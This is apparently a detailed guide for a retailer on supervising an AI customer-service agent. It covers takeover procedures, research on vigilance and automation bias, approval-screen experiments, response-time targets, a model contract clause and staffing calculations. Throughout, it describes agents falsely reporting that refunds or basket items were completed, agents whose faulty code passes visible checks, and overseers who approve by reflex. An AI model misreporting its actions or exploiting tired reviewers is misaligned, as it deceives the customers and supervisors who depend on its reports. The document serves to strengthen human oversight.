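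1. The software blocks the AI agent from sending messages or calling tools in this chat.
2. It holds every action that has not yet started, and asks the payment system what happened to the refund.
3. The supervisor's screen shows the transcript, a short summary and a list of actions, each marked as done, held or unknown.
4. The supervisor tells the customer that a person has joined, gives a name and asks whether she is hurt.
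5. The supervisor releases or cancels each held action, finishes the conversation and records why the takeover was necessary.

The deleted emails show why the block in the first step has to be in the software. If the AI agent can still act, it might refuse the refund while the supervisor is typing that it's on the way, or send a second refund after the supervisor has sent one. Even with the block, the payment system should reject duplicates, because the status of the first refund may stay unknown for a while.

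Google's software can write a summary of the chat automatically, which saves time, but the language model may repeat the AI agent's mistake. If the summary lists the refund as complete when it failed, the supervisor will pass this on, and the customer has more reason to believe it from a named person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error by an AI agent ordering a pizza. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two. The list of actions should therefore come from the shop's own records and never from the AI agent's account.

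The announcement that a person has joined should come only from that person, after they join. In Google's sample script, the caller hears "Let me get you to a live agent who can assist you" before the transfer. That is reasonable as a notice, but if the transfer fails, the customer is left waiting for someone who never joins.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends judging how well takeovers work by separately recording the time until a person acknowledges the handoff and the time until that person is in competent control. It also recommends checking what information reached them, whether the state of the task survived and what the agent did during the delay. Recording both times is useful because a supervisor can click "accept" in a second but may need a minute or more to read the chat.

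### How attention fades

Laboratory research on keeping watch began in the 1940s with Norman Mackworth, who asked people to look or listen for brief, occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the work that followed. Detection declined after the first half hour. A half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

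Some of the classic results come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, the same rate at which the retailer's chats need a person. But supervisors who respond to alerts have a more varied job than somebody watching a clock hand, and their attention may hold up better. The research applies most directly to a supervisor who scans unflagged chats for trouble. Moving that person to another task after half an hour would be sensible.

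### How trust in a machine dulls judgement

People also miss more when they believe a machine has already looked. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked those it found. The robot marked every defect for most of the session, then missed five. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

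Both groups had uncovered almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high, so a log of their activity would have shown little sign of a problem. A chat without an alert is much like a board without a mark, so supervisors may read every line and still miss a false promise.

Wrong advice from a machine can do more harm than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic, but they show that experience gives only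 partial protection.

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received error-free advice from a language model and others received advice with errors. Those who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx, even though they had AI training and could ignore the advice.

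### How well people oversee AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 tested people who were overseeing AI agents, though none of the participants were supervising customer chats.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions broke a limit the user had set. For example, the user allowed an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent then asked to send a file it had built from raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens.

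| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

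Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, though stating the consequence also made decisions faster. For a large refund, the retailer's approval screen should therefore show the amount, the relevant policy, earlier refunds on the order and the total the customer will have received.

The earlier calculation of when approval is worth its cost assumed that supervisors catch 80% of wrong refunds, which gave a threshold of €125. At the 45% that volunteers caught with the short description, the threshold would be €2 / (0.02 × 0.45), or about €222. At the 76% they caught with the best screen, it would be about €132, or somewhat more because each decision takes longer. Real supervisors may catch fewer, because people tend to miss rare errors and only 2% of the retailer's proposed refunds are wrong, whereas half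 of the actions in the experiment were unsafe.

Yan's participants did no better than those who had the fuller screens. In this experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, compared with about 60% for people who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually approved the action when prompted. The retailer should therefore set its firm limits before launch rather than leave supervisors to settle them one request at a time.

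Errors that look like successes are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 tasks the code had a fault but passed the visible checks, and participants fixed the fault in only 28. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. So a supervisor's assurance is weak evidence that a chat went well.

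A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, the retailer shouldn't expect the extra alertness after an incident to last a whole shift.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of overseeing an AI agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The method affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected them. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions but didn't improve interventions to the same degree. This is another reason to restrict what the AI agent can do, even when good supervisors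 are on duty.

### Does oversight become a formality?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current ways of overseeing AI agents wear down the overseers. As an agent takes over the work, its overseers practise less and lose the skill and awareness they need to spot mistakes. They also tire of giving approvals and start to approve by reflex. If developers then treat those approvals as signs of success and train the agent on them, it learns to produce confident, easily skimmed output that overseers scrutinise even less.

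There is plenty of evidence that users approve requests by reflex. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. Incident reports can't show how often review prevented harm, but they show a common way it fails.

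Experts take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggest a more hopeful interpretation. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%, according to a summary from CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links to a better sense of when to step in. That may be right, although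 the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people approve too readily in the short term and lose skills in the long term. The first claim looks well founded. The second is less certain for customer service, because the evidence for it comes from other work, such as programming and essay writing. People who supervise chats all day may also keep more of their skill than people who only approve requests, since they regularly have to take over and solve the problem.

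#### Which remedies are likely to work?

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors that test whether overseers are paying attention, and regular practice without AI. They also want overseers to have no personal interest in the AI agent's success. At the retailer, a manager whose bonus depends on the share of chats that the AI agent resolves alone should not be the named supervisor.

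Breaks and feedback have the best support, because they worked in the vigilance experiments. Feedback may also have helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain. The retailer could show supervisors each week which of their decisions turned out to be wrong.

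Better screens alone are a less certain remedy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that helped 12 participants find an AI agent's errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but point out that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session.

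Automatic blocks can achieve more. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that traced where each piece of data came from and blocked any action that broke the user's limits. For one AI agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, with no person involved. The retailer should automate every rule it can write precisely enough for software, and save its supervisors for cases that need judgement.

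The retailer could also look for declining attention by tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start changing their behavior to suit the measure. For example, a supervisor who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a chat open for longer without reading it. If the retailer uses AI to judge supervisors this way, the system may also count as high-risk under EU law.

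### Training, pay and strain

Supervisors probably need to know the retailer's business better than they know AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners at programming fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern makes sense, because a supervisor has to know the returns policy to notice that an AI agent has invented one. The retailer should choose experienced customer-service staff and train them on the AI agent's typical errors.

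Supervisors should also practise using the controls, because someone who has never stopped the AI agent is likely to hesitate the first time. Each new supervisor should stop it in a test environment and then take over several simulated chats, including one with a false summary. The training should encourage them to step in before a customer becomes frustrated, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest. Supervisors should also answer some ordinary chats every week, without the AI agent, to keep up their knowledge of products and policies.

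The retailer should pay supervisors an hourly wage rather than piece rates like Taobao's, so that they don't lose money by reading a conversation carefully. It should also drop any target for limiting takeovers, because the easiest way to meet such a target is to ignore alerts.

The work is likely to be harder than ordinary customer service. At eight minutes a chat, an employee who answers customers directly could handle 60 chats in eight hours. At the retailer's rate of 5%, the AI agent would have been unable to manage only three of them. A supervisor who receives 12 alerts an hour, 46% of them true, would take over about 44 such chats in the same time. Most of these customers wouldn't be angry, since only about one takeover in eight at Taobao followed an emotional alert. But the supervisor would have almost no easy chats, which give other staff a rest.

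In a TechRadar article, a chief executive at the outsourcing company HGS calls the strain of constantly checking automated output a "vigilance tax" and argues that empathy is among the first things to suffer. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the workload above. The weekly ordinary chats would give supervisors some relief as well as practice. Supervisors should also get a break after an abusive conversation and be able to pass a customer to a colleague without justifying it. If the named supervisor needs the break, the deputy takes charge and the log records the change.

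## Set and document the response times

Once its supervisors have the power to step in, the retailer has to decide how quickly they must do so. A promise to "respond within 30 seconds" is ambiguous because the 30 seconds could start at the AI agent's mistake, at the alert or when a supervisor joins the chat, and these moments can be minutes apart.

### Seven moments to record

Consider again the kettle refund that the AI agent announced but that never went through. The times below are invented.

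| Moment | Time | Where the retailer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The trouble begins | 14:02:00 | Staff mark the false message when they read the chat afterwards |
| The software detects it | 14:03:10 | The detector's log |
| The software sends an alert | 14:03:12 | The alert's creation time |
| A supervisor acknowledges the alert | 14:03:30 | The change in the alert's status |
| The supervisor takes over | 14:03:50 | The log entry for the block on the AI agent |
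| The first human message arrives | 14:04:20 | The transcript |
| The problem is solved | 14:09:00 | The payment system's record of the refund |

The supervisor responded 18 seconds after the alert, but the customer spent 2 minutes and 20 seconds with a false answer before she heard from a person. Detection took half of that time. The supervisor's response time would still have been 18 seconds if detection had taken another five minutes.

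It is still reasonable to measure supervisors' response times from the alert, because they can't respond to a warning they haven't received. But the retailer also needs a separate time limit for detecting problems, and someone responsible for meeting it. Only someone who reads the chat can tell when the trouble began, so staff will have to mark that moment in a sample of chats.

The software may already record most of the other times. Google Cloud's product for monitoring human staff timestamps each message, score and alert, and marks alerts as created or acknowledged. A buyer should check that the log also records when each alert was acknowledged, and when any ready-made measure starts counting. According to AWS, the "first response time" in Amazon Connect starts only when an employee joins the chat. If a customer waits five minutes for someone to join and gets a greeting four seconds later,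 the recorded response time is four seconds.

### Indicator, objective and agreement

Software companies have useful names for what is measured, what they aim for and what they owe if they miss it. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who keep its services running, defines them roughly as follows:

- A **service level indicator** is the measured quantity. For the retailer, it is the number of seconds from the creation of an alert until a supervisor opens the conversation, which is what "picking up" an alert means here.
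- A **service level objective** is the target for that quantity, such as 90% of alerts picked up within 30 seconds.
- A **service level agreement** is a promise to someone else, with a consequence for breaking it, such as a rebate.

Google suggests distinguishing an objective from an agreement by asking what happens if the company misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, it is almost certainly an objective. People often use "SLA" for both, and Google Cloud's *Target metrics* uses it for a contact centre's internal target. A retailer whose vendor offers an "SLA" should therefore ask what the vendor would owe if it missed the target.

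Google also advises keeping the internal target tighter than the promise, which leaves time to fix a problem before customers notice. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) cites earlier research in which some call-centre managers likewise aimed above the contractual level to be safer from penalties. If the retailer hires an outside firm to supervise its AI agent and the contract requires 90%, the firm should probably plan for a few points more.

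### Why use a percentile?

The 90th percentile is the time within which supervisors pick up 90% of alerts. It can show long waits that an average hides. If supervisors pick up 80 alerts in 10 seconds each and 20 in 110 seconds each, the average is 30 seconds, but the 90th percentile is 110 seconds.

An average also doesn't show how waiting is divided among customers. *What's in a Constraint?* shows that, in a standard queue model, a team can meet a target for the average wait equally well by serving the customer who arrived first or the one who arrived last. But serving the newest first leaves a few people waiting very long.

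The retailer should measure the total delay directly, because adding the percentiles of its parts can give the wrong figure. Suppose picking up an alert usually takes 10 seconds but takes 60 seconds for 8 alerts in 100. Writing the first message also usually takes 10 seconds but takes 60 seconds for 8 other alerts. The 90th percentile of each part is 10 seconds, and the two add up to 20. But 16 customers in 100 wait 70 seconds, so the 90th percentile of the total is 70. The sum can also be too high. With 12 slow alerts in each part instead of 8, again with no overlap, the percentiles would add up to 120 seconds, though nobody would wait more than 70.

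A percentile target puts no limit on the slowest responses. Contact Center Pipeline's *Setting Service Level Objectives in the Call Center* warns that callers outside the target wait longer than managers expect, especially in small centres. A few supervisors watching one AI agent are comparable to a very small centre, so the retailer should add a limit for nearly all alerts, such as 99% within two minutes.

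### From an eight-minute chat to a 30-second target

In an eight-minute chat, a five-minute response arrives after more than half of the conversation, even if the trouble starts with the first message. If trouble is equally likely to start at any point and every chat lasts eight minutes, the share of chats still open when a person arrives is

share still open = 1 − D / 8

where D is the delay in minutes from the start of the trouble.

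| Delay from the start of the trouble | Chats still open | Of the 30 an hour that need a person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 94% | 28 |
| 48 seconds | 90% | 27 |
| 2 minutes | 75% | 22 or 23 |
| 5 minutes | 38% | 11 |

The retailer can reach 90% of these customers before they leave if the delay averages no more than 48 seconds. If detecting the trouble and sending the alert take 18 seconds, the supervisor has an average of 30 seconds to respond. A target of responding to 90% of alerts within 30 seconds meets this limit, provided the other responses aren't extremely slow. For example, if 90% of responses took 15 seconds on average and the other 10% took two minutes, the overall average would be 25.5 seconds.

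Eighteen seconds is plausible for a false refund claim, which software can check almost at once, but not for a mood alert, which can't fire until the customer writes again. If the customer takes a minute to write, the total delay is 90 seconds and the share of chats still open falls to 81%.

The real shares may well be lower. Many false claims come in the AI agent's last message, too late for any supervisor to step in. The retailer then has to contact the customer by email or phone.

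Starting with a loose target and tightening it later, as Google recommends, is sensible for a web service that may turn out a little slower than planned. It is less sensible here, because more customers would leave before anyone reached them. If supervisors can't respond within 30 seconds in the pilot, it would be better to give the AI agent fewer chats until they can.

### What other industries promise

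| Setting | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Call centres, commonly | 80% of calls answered within 20 seconds | Custom |
| American cable companies | 90% of calls answered within 30 seconds | Federal rule |
| Large businesses in California, from January 2027 | A person within 15 minutes, or a booked callback | State law |
| Google's on-call engineers | Typically 5 minutes for urgent services, 30 for others | Allowed downtime |

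The call-centre "80/20" figure has little evidence behind it. Contact Center Pipeline's *Back to School* calls it common but says the industry has no standard because no body exists to set one. CCW Digital's *Service-Level Targets* says it is not a "gold standard" for satisfaction and argues that what happens on the call matters more than the wait.

In a 2021 survey of 224 contact-centre professionals, reported in Call Centre Helper's *Customer Patience Appears to Be at an All-Time Low*, 43% said callers wait less than a minute on average before giving up. But these were managers' reports about phone queues. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* that patience is harder to measure in chat because customers can leave without telling anyone.

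The cable standard, in the Federal Communications Commission's *Customer service obligations*, took effect in 1993, and CustomsMobile's *General Operating Requirements* still listed the rule in February 2026. It sets a separate limit of 30 seconds for transfers. The standard applies only under "normal operating conditions", which include special promotions and regular seasonal peaks but exclude storms and power cuts. A retailer could usefully copy that definition so that the Christmas rush doesn't excuse slow responses.

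California's AB 1609 is much looser. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue and carries fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Businesses must try to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes or book a callback. Fifteen minutes is nearly twice the length of the retailer's average chat, so complying with the law would not make live oversight effective. Like Spain's three-minute rule, it helps only customers who ask for a person.

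Google gives the best reasons for its on-call response times. Its engineers carry a device that alerts ("pages") them when a service fails. As Google's *Being On-Call* explains, a service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so someone has to react within minutes. One team that looked after Google's connection to the internet had three minutes to get to a computer after being paged, according to Google's podcast for engineers.

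None of these numbers directly supports 30 seconds for a chat alert, but the retailer can use Google's method of working out how much harm is tolerable and deriving the response time from that. Five minutes is too slow for one customer in an eight-minute chat. It is also slow for a fault that affects everyone, because at peak 50 more customers start a chat in that time.

### Three tiers of alert

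A customer who has had an electric shock should not wait behind one who is annoyed about a late parcel. The retailer could use these tiers, whose numbers are proposals rather than findings:

| Alert | What the software does at once | A supervisor opens the chat | First human message after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety threat | Stops the AI agent in this chat and shows safety advice that staff wrote in advance | 95% within 15 seconds | 95% within 45 seconds |
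| Wrong payment | Holds the payment and blocks others on the same order | 90% within 30 seconds | 90% within 2 minutes |
| Frustrated customer | Leaves the AI agent running | 90% within 30 seconds | 90% within 1 minute |

All response times start when the software creates the alert. Supervisors have the longest time to send a first message about a wrong payment because the money is on hold and they should check the records before writing. They have less time to message a frustrated customer because early takeovers seem to work better than late ones.

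Safety alerts will probably be rare, which makes the percentage answered on time unreliable. If there are ten in a month, one late response lowers the figure to 90%, below the 95% target. The named supervisor should therefore review every late safety alert.

Supervisors can respond quickly and still read the conversation properly if they send a short greeting, say that they are reading, and then take the time they need. In survey data reported in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), customers preferred a transfer in which the first employee passed on the context, even when it meant a longer wait. Those transfers were between people, but customers leaving an AI agent probably dislike repeating themselves just as much.

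### When the time runs out

At 52.5 alerts an hour, a team that exactly meets its 90% target is still late for about five of them, and two or three of those customers really need a person. The retailer has to decide in advance what happens to them. For a wrong payment or a frustrated customer, the software could act as follows:

1. **After 30 seconds**, it alerts a second supervisor, chosen by name. The alert also stays on the first supervisor's screen until one of them opens it.
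2. **After 60 seconds**, it stops the AI agent from making promises or changing records in that chat, except for protective steps such as freezing an account. A fixed message tells the customer that the shop has asked a colleague to look at the conversation.
3. **After two minutes**, it offers the customer a choice between waiting and a callback at a stated time, and notifies the named supervisor.

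For a safety threat, the AI agent has already stopped, so the second supervisor should get the alert after 15 seconds and the named supervisor after 30.

Many of Google's teams have a second engineer on call, and on some teams that person receives the pages the first one misses. If each of two supervisors independently missed 10% of alerts, only 1% would get past both, or about one every two hours at peak. In practice the share will be higher, because both supervisors are likely to be busy at the same time. If several alerts pass the two-minute mark together, the named supervisor should stop the AI agent from accepting new chats until the team has caught up.

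The callback needs to be booked in the retailer's system, with a reference number that comes from that system and not from the language model. The retailer should still count the alert as late even when a callback is booked, because otherwise a team could meet its target by offering everybody a callback.

### A vendor's uptime is a different promise

A vendor may promise that its monitoring software will be available for a certain percentage of the time. For example, Google's published target for Compute Engine, its service for renting computers, is 99.95%. Over a 30-day month, that allows almost 22 minutes of downtime. If those minutes fell at peak, about 216 of the retailer's chats would start during them, and roughly 11 would need a person.

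The vendor is responsible for keeping the software running and delivering alerts. The retailer, or the firm it pays to supervise, is responsible for having a person act on them. Even perfect uptime would not ensure that anyone read an alert, and a vendor's rebate after an outage does not go to the customer whose refund failed.

The retailer should also ask the vendor to commit to a delivery time for alerts, such as 99% reaching a supervisor's screen within five seconds of detection. It also needs a rule for outages. If the alerts stop working, the AI agent should answer only simple questions, and be unable to issue refunds or close accounts, until they are restored.

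### A model clause

The clause below is for a contract with an outside firm that supplies the supervisors, and a lawyer should adapt it to the rest of that contract. A retailer that uses its own staff can adopt everything but the payments as an internal policy.

> In each calendar week, the Supplier will open at least 90% of Alerts within 30 seconds and at least 99% within two minutes, and will open at least 95% of Safety Alerts within 15 seconds. The Supplier must meet these levels separately in Peak Hours and in all other Production Hours. The response time runs from the creation of the Alert until a Supervisor opens the conversation. The Supervisor must be free to read it and have the power to take it over and to hold or issue a refund. An automatic acknowledgement, a message from the AI Agent or an offer of a callback does not end the response time. An Alert counts as late if the customer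 leaves before a Supervisor opens the conversation, or if a Supervisor dismisses the Alert without reading the conversation. A failure of the Retailer's own systems excuses a delay, but promotions, seasonal peaks and planned maintenance do not. The Supplier will record the time of every Alert, opening, takeover, first message and dismissal, and will give the Retailer the complete log each week. The Supplier will credit the Retailer €2 for each minute, or part of a minute, that an Alert remains unopened after the first two minutes. If the Supplier misses any level in three weeks out of eight, the Retailer may end the contract.

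The third point settles a question about the Californian bill. CalChamber (2026), the state's business lobby, asked legislators to clarify whether any live person would satisfy the time limit or only one able to resolve the issue, and whether a callback would count. If a contract leaves this open, the supplier could meet the limit by hiring people who answer quickly but cannot resolve anything.

Recording response times matters as much as limiting them. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* criticised an early version of the bill, which had a five-minute limit, partly because it didn't require companies to record or report their response times. Without those records, the attorney general would have had trouble proving a pattern of breaches.

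### How people beat the target

Supervisors can most easily meet a 30-second target by opening each alert without reading the chat. The log then shows a quick response while the customer is still talking to an AI agent that is making mistakes. Measuring the time to the first human message helps when the supervisor takes over the chat, but not when they dismiss the alert. A colleague should therefore reread a random sample of chats with dismissed alerts each week and record how many needed a person.

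Another way is to **give up on alerts that are already late**. Under a pure percentile target, an alert that has waited 31 seconds can't make the score worse, so a supervisor scores better by opening a new one. Call Centre Helper's *Is 80/20 Still a Reasonable Service Level?* repeats "horror stories" of centres that sent callers to the back of the queue once they had waited more than 20 seconds. These are anecdotes, but a pure percentile target does create this incentive. The model clause's credit for each late minute gives the supplier a reason to open old alerts too.

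A supplier can also **let quiet hours make up for busy ones**. Suppose the retailer has 52.5 alerts an hour during four peak hours and 20 an hour during the rest of the day. If supervisors respond on time to 98% of quiet-hour alerts but only 75% of peak-hour alerts, the daily figure is still just over 90%. *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers* describes a call centre that gave its contract customers priority only off-peak, when they needed it least, and shows that percentile contracts make this rational. Tava Olsen, one of the researchers, said in WashU's *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005) that the neglected 20% of calls could face extremely long delays with no contractual penalty. This is why peak hours are judged separately in the model clause.

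Finally, a team can improve its response times by **raising fewer alerts**. If the retailer moves from the middle threshold to the strict one, alerts fall by almost half and supervisors find it much easier to answer within 30 seconds. But the number of misses doubles, and response times exclude these customers because no alert was raised for them. The people who have to meet the target should therefore not control the thresholds, and every report of response times should include the estimated number of misses.

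## Work out how many supervisors each hour needs

Supervisors can open an alert within 30 seconds only if one of them is free when it arrives. The retailer therefore has to estimate how much work its alerts create and keep more supervisors on duty than that work would occupy.

### From alerts to workload

At peak, the middle alert threshold produces 24 true alerts and 28.5 false alarms an hour. Suppose a true alert takes six minutes, because the supervisor joins partway through an eight-minute chat, and a false alarm takes one minute to read and dismiss. That makes 24 × 6 + 28.5 × 1 = 172.5 minutes of work an hour. Dividing by 60 gives the offered workload, 2.875, which is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if no alert had to wait.

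Three supervisors have 180 minutes an hour between them, which would be enough if the alerts came at regular intervals. But five may arrive in one minute and none in the next ten, and supervisors can't save the idle minutes for later.

### The Erlang C formula

Call centres deal with this using Erlang C, a formula named after Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied how many lines a telephone exchange needs. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to people who help driverless cars remotely. It gives the chance that a new alert finds every supervisor busy:

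P = X / (S + X)

where

- N is the number of supervisors on duty
- A is the offered workload (here 2.875), which must be smaller than N
- X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A), where N! means 1 × 2 × … × N
- S is the sum of Aⁱ / i! for every whole number i from 0 to N − 1.

A second formula turns this into the share of alerts that supervisors pick up in time:

share within t = 1 − P × e^(−(N − A) × t / h)

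Here t is the 30-second target, e is about 2.718, and h is the average time an alert takes. For the retailer, h is 172.5 / 52.5 minutes, or about 197 seconds.

| Supervisors on duty | Alerts that must wait | Picked up within 30 seconds | Average wait | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 10% | 24 minutes | 96% |
| 4 | 46% | 61% | 80 seconds | 72% |
| 5 | 21% | 85% | 19 seconds | 58% |
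| 6 | 8% | 95% | 5 seconds | 48% |
| 7 | 3% | 98% | 1 second | 41% |

The 90% target therefore needs six supervisors. The formula assumes that a free supervisor opens an alert instantly. If noticing and opening it takes ten seconds, the share falls to 94%, so six are still enough. Each would receive about nine alerts an hour, below the rough maximum of 12.

To keep six supervisors on duty, the retailer needs about nine on the roster, assuming that 30% of paid time goes to breaks, training and similar absences (6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6). The retailer should replace the assumed 30% with a figure from its own records.

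Six supervisors would miss two of the stricter limits in the model clause. They would open 98.7% of alerts within two minutes, against the required 99%, and 93% of safety alerts within 15 seconds, against the required 95%. Seven would meet every limit. The result also depends on the estimate that true alerts take six minutes each. If they took eight, six supervisors would open only 84% of alerts within 30 seconds, and the retailer would need a seventh for that reason alone.

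### Alert thresholds change the staffing

In *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, Besanson (2026) argues that a company can't set its escalation rules independently of its staffing. For example, with the same handling times, the retailer needs five supervisors for the strict threshold, six for the middle one and seven for the loose one. The middle threshold catches six more chats an hour than the strict one, and the loose threshold catches only three more than the middle one.

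False alarms make up more than half of the alerts but only a sixth of the work, so a detector that raised none would reduce the number of supervisors needed by only one.

Larger teams are also more efficient. If the share of chats that needed a person doubled from 5% to 10%, the retailer would need nine supervisors, not double the team to 12, because a larger team is less likely to be busy all at once.

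### When alerts arrive together

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently, but a broken payment system triggers many at once. If 40 of the 80 open chats raise an alert within a minute, six supervisors who spend six minutes on each will take 40 minutes to get through them. Another 400 customers will have started a chat by then.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how many remote helpers driverless cars need. In their model, one car's call for help creates a batch of tasks, because software asks many people at once about different things that might happen next. The centre needs exactly twice the staff when the batches double in size, but less than twice the staff when calls become twice as frequent. A manager who counted only the average number of tasks per hour would always hire too few people.

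Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge in requests for human help in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the backlog of requests delayed some answers enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

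Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That shortens the queue, but it also removes some human checks in unusual conditions, when they may be most useful. The retailer has a safer option because a refund can wait, unlike a car in a junction. It can group the 40 alerts into one, have the named supervisor turn off refunds, and send the affected customers a fixed message. Hiring enough people to answer 40 simultaneous alerts would leave nearly all of them idle on any other day.

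### Several chats at once, and customers who leave

The formula also assumes that each supervisor deals with one alert at a time. Support staff usually handle several chats at once, because customers take time to type. At Taobao, workers had an average of 3.14 chats open when a new one began, and Wang and colleagues found that they were active in each for about 248 of its 462 seconds.

If the retailer's supervisors could each handle two chats at once without slowing down, three supervisors could handle six chats and would meet the target on paper. But each would receive 17.5 alerts an hour, well over the maximum of 12, and replies would probably slow as well. It makes sense to launch with six supervisors and test two chats at a time during the pilot.

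Erlang C also assumes that customers never give up waiting, so it recommends somewhat more staff than an ordinary call centre needs. This isn't a good reason for a retailer to cut the team. With four supervisors, the 46% of alerts that had to wait would wait nearly three minutes on average. Some of those customers would leave, which would shorten the queue, but they would leave with a wrong answer that no supervisor had corrected.

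### How many machines can one person oversee?

Staffing ratios vary widely for vehicles that are assisted or driven remotely. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though the whole fleet may not be on the road at once. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that remotely driven freight vehicles needed 0.6 operators each to keep queues close to zero.

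The difference comes mostly from the kind of work involved. Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars and don't watch them continuously, whereas the freight operators do the driving. A ratio of people to machines is therefore of little use without the number of requests per hour and the minutes each one takes.

Those figures can be hard to get. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-car companies the office questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. If an AI-agent vendor tells the retailer that one supervisor can oversee 50 conversations, the retailer should ask for the same two figures and not sign without them.

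The retailer's ratio, six supervisors for 80 open chats, is about one to 13. That is much less favourable than Waymo's, but the retailer's AI agent also needs help far more often. Goodall assumed that a driverless car would request help once every 397 hours of driving, a rate taken from Waymo's tests in 2018. With 80 chats open and 30 an hour needing a person, the AI agent needs help about once every 2.7 hours of conversation, roughly 150 times as often as Goodall assumed for the cars.

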